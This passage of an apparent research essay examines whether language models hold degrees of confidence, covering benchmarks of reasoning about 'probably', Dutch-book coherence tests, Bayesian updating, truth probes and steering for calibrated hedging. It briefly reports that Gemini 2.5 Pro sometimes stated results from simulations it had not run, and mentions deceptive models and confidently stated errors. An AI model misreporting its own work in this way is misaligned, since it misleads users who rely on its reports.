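Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, and the highest was 0.675. Hasan and colleagues conclude that most models answer from a fixed bias towards "yes" or "no". This conclusion is convincing for many of the smaller models. Only 10 of the 29 had a floor above 0.5 even on affirmative questions alone.

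But some of the stronger models did much better on the affirmative questions. On both valid and invalid inferences, Gemma 4 31B was right about 98% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 at least 87%. Their overall floors are low mainly because they did badly on invalid inferences with negated questions, where the answer key may be wrong.

### Checking the answer key

One such question would be "Savir might be at the party. Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The answer key gives "yes", because "might" doesn't imply "probably". But "might" doesn't imply "not probably" either, so a careful reader would say the answer can't be determined. If forced to choose, she could reasonably answer "no", since the premise doesn't show that the claim is false.

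The answer key is correct for questions worded "Is it invalid to conclude that...?", because they ask about the inference itself. On questions about whether a conclusion is valid or invalid, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rounded to 1.00. Its floor of 0.675 therefore seems due more to the other wordings than to any failure to understand "probably".

The largest gaps between supposedly equivalent questions have a similar explanation. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" with versions that use "not correct" and "not valid". Gemma 4 12B scored 77.6% on the first pair and 13.7% on the second. The averages over all models were 52.3% and 33.6%.

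Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that "Is it not correct that...?" can be a way of asking for agreement. A model that took it that way and judged every inference correctly would say "yes" on the 11 valid templates out of 15, or 73% of the time, and all of its answers would be marked wrong. Gemma 4 12B said "yes" 75.6% of the time, and 86.3% of its answers were marked wrong. Always saying "yes" would have got only 73% wrong, so the model seems to have judged most of the inferences correctly but taken the question as a request for agreement.

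The printed list of valid patterns also contains a mistake. It gives chancy modus tollens as the inference from "Probably, if *p* then *q*" and "Probably not *q*" to "Probably not *p*", which is invalid if "probably" means a probability above 1/2.

Suppose Savir and Ashwin have each been invited to ten parties. Both come to four of them, Savir comes alone to four, and neither comes to the other two. Let *p* be "Savir comes" and *q* be "Ashwin comes", and read "if *p* then *q*" as "not-*p* or *q*", as elementary logic does. Taking the shares of parties as probabilities:

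$$P(\text{not-}p \text{ or } q) = 0.6, \qquad P(\text{not-}q) = 0.6, \qquad P(\text{not-}p) = 0.2$$

Both premises are probable, but Savir probably does come.

Holliday and colleagues stress that almost no theorist accepts this reading of "if". But the inference also fails if the first premise means that *q* is probable given *p*. Suppose Savir comes to 20 of 25 parties, and Ashwin comes to 12 of those 20 and to no others. The probability that Ashwin comes given that Savir does is 0.6. Ashwin stays away from 13 of the 25 parties, a probability of 0.52, but Savir stays away from only 5, a probability of 0.2.

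The sample prompt uses a conditional without "probably": if Savir is going to the party, then so is Ashwin. With this premise, the inference is valid, because Savir is absent whenever Ashwin is. Savir's absence is therefore at least as probable as Ashwin's, and "yes" is the right answer.

If the other prompts for this pattern follow the sample, the mistake is only in the printed formula and doesn't affect the scores. If some of them used "Probably, if...", the answer key would be wrong for those prompts. The same mismatch occurs in a pattern that goes from a conditional to "*q* is at least as likely as *p*". In the example with ten parties, the conditional is probable, yet Ashwin comes to four parties and Savir to eight. The sample prompt for this pattern also has an unqualified conditional and is fine.

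Neither pattern accounts for the overall result. Hasan and colleagues also calculated the floor using only the three invalid patterns and the four simplest valid ones, which excludes both. Ten of the 29 models were then above 0.5. This calculation still includes the negated questions, so it doesn't remove the problem with "Is it false that...?".

### Coherent numbers

GPT-5 did much better on a related task. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, asked it for numerical probabilities that Biden or Trump would win particular states in the 2020 US election, and compared its answers with people's. GPT-5's probabilities for the two candidates in a state almost always added up to 100%. It rated two results together as more likely than one of them alone in 18.8% of such judgements, compared with 58.5% for people.

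GPT-5 had access to its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single results came first. It could therefore have made the two candidates' figures add up to 100 by subtracting one figure from 100 to get the other. Imannezhad and colleagues didn't test how much this mattered.

Their results don't conflict with those of Hasan and colleagues, who tested different models, asked about words instead of numbers, and mostly switched off reasoning. But they suggest that poor performance on quick yes-or-no questions doesn't show that models in general can't reason coherently about probability.

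### Right inferences without the right confidence

Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that a model's use of "probably" is related to its own confidence. In each test, the model is given a premise such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party" and has to infer what follows. The tests don't measure whether the model uses "probably" when it should. A model that wrote "probably Canberra" regardless of its confidence could still infer correctly that the capital might be Canberra and that this is not certain.

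The inferences don't determine how much confidence "probably" expresses. Each of the 13 patterns has the same correct answer whether "probably" requires a probability above 0.5 or above 0.9, provided the conditionals are unqualified. Two models could therefore give identical answers to every question even if "probably Canberra" expresses quite different levels of confidence in each.

The objection applies mainly to hedges about the model's own answers. When a model writes that the box might be empty for all Anna knows, the hedge is about Anna's knowledge, so the model's own confidence is irrelevant.

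Brandom could reply that he doesn't limit meaning to inferences between sentences. As Arai and Tsugawa explain, his inferentialism also covers the circumstances in which a word is appropriate, and these can involve perception. A speaker who says "probably Canberra" would then need some entitlement to say it. For a model, this could come from a good record, if the answers it marks with "probably" are right often enough. Calibration would then be part of using the word correctly, but agreement with the model's internal confidence would not.

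But calibration alone is a weak standard, because a model that is right often enough could meet it by attaching "probably" to every answer. To hedge more on the answers that are likely to be wrong, a model has to detect some difference between them and the others. So even if an inferentialist can explain what "probably" means without mentioning an internal signal, a model needs such a signal to use the word informatively about its own answers.

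## The doubt whether models have beliefs or degrees of confidence at all

A signal that helps a model hedge on the answers more likely to be wrong isn't necessarily a degree of confidence. For example, a model might hedge whenever a question contains a rare name. Its hedges could be informative even if it were no less sure of those answers, just as a smoke alarm can indicate a fire without being sure there is one. If models have no degrees of confidence, their use of "probably" can't express one, though the word may still be useful to readers.

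### Three claims about credences

Researchers often write that a model is, for example, 80% confident in an answer. Keeling and Street claim that researchers mean such statements literally, that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences (degrees of confidence), and that current methods may fail to measure credences even if models have them.

In support of the first claim, Keeling and Street note that the statements look like descriptions and that researchers support them with measurements. Researchers also attribute confidence in claims about the world, such as who directed a film, and not only in claims about which token comes next, so "the model is 75% confident" isn't just shorthand for the probability of a token. Many of them say they want honest models, and warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if the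 model has a confidence of its own to be honest about, so Keeling and Street conclude that these researchers mean more than a useful figure with no mental state behind it. An engineer who just wants to filter out wrong answers may mean less, and Keeling and Street allow for such exceptions.

For the second claim, they take a credence to be a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour, not just a summary of an agent's choices. A model's credences would be the same kind of state as a person's, but in a computer instead of a brain. A model's own reports are weak evidence for such states, because a model trained on human text would learn to write "I'm fairly sure" whether or not it had credences. A better argument is that credences might best explain what models can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout.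 Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language.

Probes offer some evidence that models have beliefs, since they can predict from a model's activations whether a sentence is true. But Keeling and Street note that probes would also succeed if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true claims. Even a state that resembles belief might not come in degrees.

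The third claim concerns measurement. When a model states its confidence, it samples the number from a distribution, so a single report is partly a matter of chance. This alone is not a serious problem, because one can average many reports. But the spread of a model's answers also depends on settings the user chooses, such as the temperature. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at the temperature used in training, usually 1, without excluding any tokens, but they still see no explanation of why the answers should then reflect credences. Later evidence that a stored confidence signal influences models' ratings provides part of an explanation, but only for ratings.

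Reading confidence off the probability of "yes" has its own difficulties. Suppose a model, asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30, other affirmations such as "Sure" 0.05, "No" 0.05, "Probably" 0.50 and irrelevant tokens 0.10. Taking "Yes" alone gives a credence of 0.30, but ignores "Sure". Adding the affirmations gives 0.35, which is still too low if the irrelevant tokens say nothing about Canberra. One can correct for those by dividing by the total for affirmations and denials:

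$$\mathrm{cr}(p) = \frac{P(\text{affirmation})}{P(\text{affirmation}) + P(\text{denial})} = \frac{0.35}{0.35 + 0.05} \approx 0.88$$

Keeling and Street reject this formula too, because it leaves out "probably", which expresses an attitude to the claim just as "yes" does. They see no obvious way to combine the 0.50 for "Probably" with the 0.35 for affirmations. Rewording the question can also change all the probabilities.

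Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) adopt the same formula in *Are Language Models Rational?* and leave out hedges on purpose. They want to ask whether a model's hedges match its credences, and a definition of credence that included hedges would partly guarantee the match. That is a good reason to leave hedges out, but it doesn't show that 0.88 is the model's credence. In this example, the formula uses only 0.40 of the probability and excludes the model's most likely answer, "Probably".

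### From knowing to believing

A simple argument seems to show that models have beliefs. Models correctly answer many questions about the world, so they know things, and on almost every philosophical account, whoever knows something also believes it.

Hofweber and colleagues set out this argument but consider it too simple, because giving people knowledge is not the same as having it. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Unlike a dictionary, a model can combine information to answer questions that nobody has written down. But a navigation system also does this when it works out a new route, and few people would say that it has beliefs. Correct answers alone therefore don't establish that a model has knowledge, from which the argument would infer that it has beliefs.

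Hofweber and colleagues' own test for belief is whether an internal state is supposed to be true. Someone who believes she is the head chef of a French restaurant is mistaken if she isn't, whereas someone who only imagines it is not. Pre-training adjusts a model to predict text, so its internal states serve their purpose if they help with prediction, whether or not they are true. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models with only this training generally lack beliefs. Training that rewards truthful answers could give the states the further purpose of being true, as could giving the model a camera or a collection of texts chosen for their truth, so these models might have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback poses a difficulty because it rewards what the raters take to be true.

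Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that the goal of a training process doesn't settle how a system achieves it. Evolution favoured reproduction, not truth, but people still track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them reproduce. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that a belief must have truth as its purpose, as well as tracking it. They would then have to explain how human beliefs acquired that purpose through evolution, and why a model's internal states could not acquire it by helping to predict text.

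Even a successful argument from knowledge would show only that models have beliefs, not that they have degrees of confidence. Moon's deer has beliefs but no degrees of confidence. If models were like the deer, a model could believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it would have no degree of confidence for "probably" to express.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs among a model's internal states instead of arguing from its answers. Their conditions for counting a state as a belief are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

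Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform well. A state meets this condition if a probe can use it to tell true sentences from false ones on subjects the model should have learned about. But meeting it is not enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect a model's beliefs, and Levinstein and Herrmann later tested them on sentences with negations, such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained partly on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that matches truth only in affirmative sentences.

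If a state is coherent, the probabilities read off it for a claim and its negation should add up to 1. Sentences that mean the same thing, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", should get the same probability. The method for reading off probabilities must also work for combined sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. The probes that failed on negations also fail this test. But other states could pass it, such as one that marks claims that are both true and easy to verify.

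A state is uniform if the same way of reading it works for every subject, so a probe trained on sentences about cities should also work on sentences about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found cases in which the direction in the activations that separates true sentences from false ones differed between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. But uniformity is partly a practical condition, because it lets researchers read a model's beliefs on new subjects. A model without it might still track the truth in different ways for different kinds of sentences.

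Finally, the model has to use the state as a belief. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers move the activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the state. If it still recommends the umbrella, the state has failed this test. It is generally hard to test whether a model uses a state this way, because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but lead them to write different things. The confidence signal that influences models' ratings has passed a test of this kind, but only for one narrow use.

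### Truth directions and context

If truth directions encode beliefs, readings along them should change with evidence and with nothing else. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), using Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with and without instruction tuning. In one set of examples, the model read a description of a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by a second sentence, such as "The children are wet". They compared the probe's reading for the second sentence after the description with its reading when the description was missing, unrelated or replaced by random characters.

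The probes generally responded to relevant premises, as they should if they measure belief. But premises that had no bearing on the second sentence often changed the readings too, and some changes went the wrong way. The kinds of error depended on the layer, the model and the data. Schouten and colleagues also moved the activations for a premise along the truth direction to see whether the reading for the second sentence changed. Their results suggest that the direction affects the model's inferences, though other things may affect them too.

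The response to relevant premises is compatible with belief, since people also change their minds when they get new information, but it makes a reading harder to interpret. If a novel says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a high reading for "Sydney is the capital" may reflect what is true in the story rather than what the model takes to be true of Australia. The response to irrelevant premises is a more direct problem, because it means the reading partly measures something other than the truth of the sentence. So these directions may contribute to something like belief, but a probe's reading is not simply the model's credence.

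### Dutch books

Coherence is easier to test on the probabilities that a model states or assigns. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by someone's own probabilities but that together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to A, "Canberra is the capital", and also 0.6 to not-A. By these figures, $0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, and $0.60 is also a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A is false. Someone who buys both tickets pays $1.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so the result is the same in either case:

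$$1 - (0.6 + 0.6) = -0.2$$

The model has no money to lose, but the guaranteed loss of $0.20 shows that no probability measure fits both figures.

Incoherent figures are also less accurate than they could be. Whichever of the two claims is true, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Figures of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.50 in either case. Hofweber and colleagues use James Joyce's general version of this argument to conclude that a model that aims at the truth should have coherent credences.

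Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using Dutch books to measure the degree of incoherence. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when some probability measure fits all of them, so a Dutch book test covers everything the laws of probability require of the figures. The largest guaranteed loss for a fixed total stake measures how incoherent they are. This loss is $0.10 per $1 ticket in the Canberra example, and would be $0.01 if both figures were 0.51.

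Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the forecasts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. They used 30 scenarios about future events, ten for each of three rules. One rule is that a more demanding claim can't be more probable than a less demanding one, so a film can't be more likely to get a rating of at least 95% than one of at least 90%. Another is that different descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. The third is that the probabilities of alternatives that cover every case must add up to 1.

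When the models answered each question in a separate chat, they broke the rules more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When they answered related questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini, and Gemma broke a rule in only one of the 30 scenarios. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting shared representation to draw on in separate chats. But in one chat, a model can calculate each figure from its earlier ones, as GPT-5 could have done with its election forecasts, so the lower rates may reflect arithmetic. The higher rates in separate chats are also hard to interpret, because a count of Dutch books does not measure the size of the guaranteed losses.

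### Changing probabilities in response to evidence

Credences should also change as Bayes' theorem requires when evidence comes in. If some evidence is four times as probable on one hypothesis as on another, it should multiply the odds of the first against the second by four. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this on models from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters, that had only been pre-trained. In one example, the evidence is "I prefer reading social observers", and the hypotheses are "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as endings of "My favourite author is".

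For each pair of hypotheses *c*₁ and *c*₂ and each piece of evidence *x*, they used token probabilities to compare two quantities:

$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}} = \log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, over 6,460 comparisons, between the change that Bayes' theorem requires and the change that the model made. It generally increased with model size, from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 in the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Even that Qwen model moved in the direction that the theorem requires in only 76% of comparisons.

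Every model changed its probabilities too little. The correlation coefficient doesn't measure this, because a model that always made half the required change would still have a perfect correlation. For the largest Qwen model, the observed change rose by only 0.48 for each unit of expected change. At that rate, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by four would only about double them.

Imran and colleagues doubt that token probabilities are a good stand-in for credences, and the example about authors supports them. A high probability for "Jane Austen" is a prediction of what some speaker will say, and the model need not believe anything about its own favourite author. The study shows that text prediction becomes more coherent as these models grow, but this does not establish that their beliefs become more coherent.

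A different test needs no outside evidence. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all earlier answers still in view. A model learns nothing about the world from its own answers, so its probabilities should not shift in a predictable direction. If θₙ stands for its probabilities after *n* answers, then for any number *k* of further answers:

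$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{n+k} \mid \text{answers so far}] = \theta_n$$

If a model will, on average, give Canberra a probability of 0.7 after three more answers, it should give it 0.7 already. The models broke this rule early on. In a detailed example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then became stable. Adding a few independently sampled answers to the prompt reduced the drift, and so did fine-tuning.

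Kim and colleagues treat the stable probabilities as the model's true belief, but another of their results casts doubt on this. On a common-sense test, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when they took its answer from a long run of repeated answers with no independent answers in the prompt. The model may have been continuing the pattern of its own earlier answers. They also note that stability is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian coherence.

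Reasoning before answering makes a large difference. Filbry and colleagues tested five models, including Gemma 4 31B, on two tasks. In a game of twenty questions about animals, they compared a model's probabilities with those that followed from its own judgments about each answer. If a model rates "It swims" as three times as likely to be true of an otter as of a fox, that answer should triple the odds of an otter over a fox. In the other task, the model had to identify an invented protein from experiments, and the prompt gave all the required probabilities.

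Without reasoning, all five models strayed far from Bayes' theorem after a few pieces of evidence. By the end, they gave the right hypothesis at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments did. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions in the animal game, and it matched the ideal Bayesian on the simpler protein problems. On the harder protein problems, which required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported results from simulations it had not run, but it did well once it could run code.

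The protein task shows that models can calculate what someone should believe. A student can do the same in a statistics exam without having any view about proteins. The animal game is better evidence about a model's own probabilities, because both sides of the comparison come from the model. But here too, the improvement may come from applying the rule in writing rather than from credences that already followed it.

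### How much incoherence is too much

People have credences even when they are incoherent. The people whom Imannezhad and colleagues compared with GPT-5 often gave incoherent probabilities for election results, but nobody would conclude that they had no degrees of confidence about the election. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a toaster, to which the norms of rationality don't apply, from a person with contradictory beliefs, who violates them. On their view, credences should be coherent but don't have to be coherent to count as credences, so a model that gives 0.6 to both A and not-A may have credences but be irrational. They add that a model's training text contradicts itself, so the model may become incoherent by learning it well.

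But there must be some limit to how incoherent beliefs can be. Herrmann and Levinstein point to the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who held that having beliefs at all requires some coherence. The kind of incoherence probably matters more than the amount. If someone says that the chance of rain is 0.6 and the chance of no rain is 0.5, repeats both figures the next day and takes an umbrella, she has fairly clear degrees of confidence, even though they add up to more than 1. If her figure for rain swung widely whenever the question was reworded, or after she heard a string of random letters, it would be hard to say which figure was her degree of confidence.

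The models' failures in separate chats look more like the second case. But each chat starts without the earlier answers, and people who had forgotten their earlier answers might also contradict them. Andrews suggests testing coherence only within a single role, because it isn't clear that a model's answers in different roles should agree. Perhaps a credence belongs to a model in a particular conversation rather than to the model in general. A model could express such a credence by writing "probably Canberra" in one chat, even if it might write "probably Sydney" in another.

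Small inconsistencies in a model's probabilities would hardly affect its use of "probably". If a model gave 0.85 to Canberra and 0.20 to "not Canberra", a Dutch book would be possible, but only Canberra would pass the threshold of 1/2 for "probably". If it gave 0.6 to each, it could say both "It's probably Canberra" and "It's probably not Canberra", and the user couldn't tell from either sentence which answer the model favors.

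## Whether the signal is missing or badly expressed

A model's internal states may contain information about its accuracy that its words don't convey, whether or not those states count as credences. Suppose two models both write "certainly Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. In the first, a probe gives the answer a low chance of being right, so better wording could have warned the user. In the second, every measurement looks the same as when the model correctly names Paris as the capital of France. Better wording couldn't help there, because the model has no information that would support a warning.

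The report view and the habit view differ most on whether the signal is missing or badly expressed. If confidence statements report a model's best assessment of its answer, as the report view holds, poor statements are a sign of poor information. On the habit view, they are habits of speech, so a model may have good information that its statements don't reflect.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

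Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models have information about their own accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem, and another asked it only to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that it could solve it. They saved the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and fitted a linear probe to each set. They trained the accuracy probe to predict the share of 50 sampled answers that were correct, and the confidence probe to predict the stated number.

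In the version of Qwen2.5 7B without assistant training, the accuracy probe reached an *R*² of up to 0.55 on new questions and the confidence probe up to 0.85. But the two probes' weights pointed in directions nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer (0 means a right angle and 1 means identical directions). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information needed for honest confidence statements but fails to use it in making them.

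Orthogonal directions can still give correlated readings. If **w**₁ and **w**₂ are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_1 \cdot h,\ w_2 \cdot h) = w_1^{\top}\,\Sigma\,w_2$$

which can be large even when *w*₁ · *w*₂ = 0. Imagine activations with only two coordinates, one for accuracy and one for stated confidence. The directions are at right angles, but if both coordinates rise and fall together from question to question, the stated confidence tracks accuracy perfectly. A small cosine is also unremarkable in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are usually almost orthogonal. And a model could read the accuracy signal at one layer and write the result along another direction at the next.

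Other tests by Miao and Ungar are more informative. They extracted the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and found that these explained at most about 6% of the variation in stated confidence. If the ratings were based on the accuracy signal, those directions should have explained much more. However, the accuracy signal was weaker in this analysis, with an *R*² of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Steering along the confidence direction raised and lowered the stated numbers, so that direction influences what the model writes. Testing whether the accuracy signal also influences the ratings would require steering along the accuracy direction.

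### Rating and solving in one prompt

Miao and Ungar also prompted the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem. For this comparison, they defined the accuracy and confidence directions by differences between average activations, such as those for high- and low-accuracy questions, instead of by probe weights. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to +0.26. With the combined prompt, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so high stated confidence was partly associated with the activation pattern of questions the model tends to get wrong.

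They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model confuses effort with competence. But the combined prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason. The reversal shows that the relation between the two signals depends on the task the model is preparing for. It gives no evidence that reasoning harms confidence statements, and Podolak and Verma found that reasoning at length before the final answer improved these statements.

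These results are compatible with the evidence that ratings draw on a stored assessment, because the experiments measured different things. Kumaran and colleagues mainly studied how Gemma 3 27B rates a finished answer. Miao and Ungar's smaller models rated their chances before answering, and the accuracy probe predicted success, not the rating. A rating can faithfully reflect a stored assessment even if that assessment is a poor guide to accuracy. The two findings would conflict only if the stored assessment contained all the information available to the model. Present evidence supports the report view's claim that ratings come from an internal state and the habit view's claim that they can leave out useful information.

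### Good information on the wrong scale

A confidence statement can also contain the right information and still be badly calibrated. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to the activations of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events, during its reasoning. They compared the probe's estimates with the probabilities the model stated at the end. Over 3,020 forecasts, the probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, about half the 0.093 of the stated probabilities. The two separated right from wrong forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities.

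The stated probabilities were too high at the upper end. Forecasts at 0.93 were correct 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were correct 44% of the time. A user who knew this could read 0.93 as 0.70, which would improve calibration without changing the order of the forecasts. The probe had learned the right scale from forecasts with known outcomes, but the stated probabilities were not corrected in this way before the comparison. So the result shows that this model's stated probabilities were miscalibrated, but not that it had hidden knowledge of which forecasts would fail.

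GLM-4.5-Air provides better evidence of unused information. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the stated probability, and the advantage remained when Sarfati and colleagues excluded reasoning in which the model had already written a probability. Rescaling the stated probabilities without changing their order can't close this gap. In the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the remaining advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

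In Eternis-Forecaster 8B, probes at the end of the prompt predicted accuracy with an AUROC of about 0.76, before the model had reasoned or answered. Information about accuracy can therefore exist early enough to influence a spontaneous "probably" that comes before the answer, although this doesn't show that it does.

### Errors without a warning signal

Sometimes a model has little signal to express. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* reports that severely darkening photographs of food cut Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 99% to 22%, but lowered its stated confidence by only 0.03 and its average token probability by 0.06. Even the token probabilities could no longer reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling the stated confidence with a setting fitted on clean images made its calibration error worse. A probe might have found information that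 was absent from both measures, but neither measure could have supported a useful warning.

A more general difficulty is that a model can be consistently wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models, each with a probe, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They defined accuracy as the probability of the correct option, and compared the predictions with this measure of how concentrated the model's answers were:

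$$\mathrm{Consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log p_i$$

Here *M* is the number of options and *p*ᵢ the probability of option *i*. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of three others, including the correct one. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88.

The confidence numbers that untrained models stated had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, and the training raised this to 0.73. But when Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, its predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were far too high on many questions that the model consistently got wrong. Yax and colleagues suggest that a false belief can produce the same internal signal as a true one. If so, a model that always answers "Sydney" may have no internal sign that the answer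 is wrong.

### Shifting hedges to match uncertainty

Where repeated answers do reveal uncertainty, researchers can try to bring the wording into line with it. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, did this by steering. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers each question several times, with a prompt that encourages it to express uncertainty. A larger model scores how much doubt each answer expresses, and the average is the question's verbal uncertainty.
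2. At each layer, the researchers compute a steering vector *r* of length 1 from the questions with the most and the least verbal uncertainty, using the activations at each question's last token.
3. They sample more answers, group them by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups, which they call semantic uncertainty. If 15 answers name Canberra and 5 name Sydney, it is 0.56. If all 20 name Canberra, it is 0.
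4. Where a detector flags a likely wrong answer, they add a multiple of *r* to the activations, depending on how far the wording falls short of the semantic uncertainty.

With both kinds of uncertainty on comparable scales, the multiple is

$$\alpha = \min\bigl(\max(u_{\text{semantic}} - u_{\text{verbal}},\ 0),\ \alpha_{\max}\bigr)$$

If semantic uncertainty is 0.7 and the wording expresses 0.2, α is 0.5, unless that exceeds the maximum. If the wording already expresses 0.8, α is 0 rather than negative, so the method can add doubt but not remove it.

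Adding *r* made all three of the smaller models sound less sure, and subtracting it made them sound more sure. A direction found on one set of trivia questions also worked on two others. The table shows averages over the three sets, as percentages of all questions. "Confident errors" are wrong answers with little or no hedging. Before steering, almost all wrong answers were confident errors.

| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | All errors after | Refusals before | Refusals after | Correct before | Correct after |
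|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 25.7 | 19.1 | 27.9 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 | 29.1 | 35.4 | 7.8 | 21.2 | 45.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 34.6 | 43.1 | 16.2 | 22.1 | 35.7 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 | 23.5 | 27.0 | 6.1 | 10.1 | 64.1 | 62.9 |

Confident errors fell by about 30% on average, relative to their original rate, and much of the drop came from refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 percentage points, but wrong answers that were now hedged accounted for only 3.4 of those points. In Qwen2.5 7B, they accounted for 8.5 of 13.5 points.

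Random vectors also produced part of the effect. On one question set, they lowered Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2%, while the verbal-uncertainty direction lowered them to 26.2%. On another, random vectors produced most of the reduction that the verbal-uncertainty direction did.

Ji and colleagues show that a model's hedging can be changed without retraining, and that its wording often leaves out uncertainty that appears when it answers the same question repeatedly. But their procedure makes the wording match the uncertainty from outside the model, by measuring semantic uncertainty and adding a corresponding amount of doubt. Miao and Ungar did something similar with numerical confidence. They used a probe to estimate expected accuracy and steered the stated confidence towards it, which cut the calibration error on mathematics problems from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and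 from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen.

### Asking for faithful wording

Prompting is easier than steering, but less reliable. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on a measure that averages faithfulness equally over all levels of intrinsic confidence. That is only a modest improvement on a model that never hedges, which would score 0.5. Its decisiveness would always be 1, so its faithfulness would equal its confidence, which averages 0.5 when every level from 0 to 1 has equal weight.

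Miao and Ungar also tested SteerConf, which combines ratings from cautious and confident prompts. It improved calibration in Mistral and Qwen but raised Llama's error from 0.149 to 0.463. Another approach is to rewrite the hedges after the model has answered. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that such a system consistently did better than prompting, though it acknowledges that the rewritten hedges can be no better than the confidence estimate they are based on.

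Training can build the connection into the model. In 2024, Band and colleagues trained models to convey in words how likely their claims were to be correct, which is called linguistic calibration. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead trains models to match their hedges to their own confidence. Its method estimates confidence from repeated answers, adds a matching hedge to each claim and trains the model on the results. A model trained this way should hedge an answer it gives inconsistently, but it would still confidently state a mistake it makes consistently. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) tries to address this by first teaching a model to express how consistent its answers are, then correcting these confidence estimates with a small set of questions whose answers are known.

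### Why some rewards favour honest numbers

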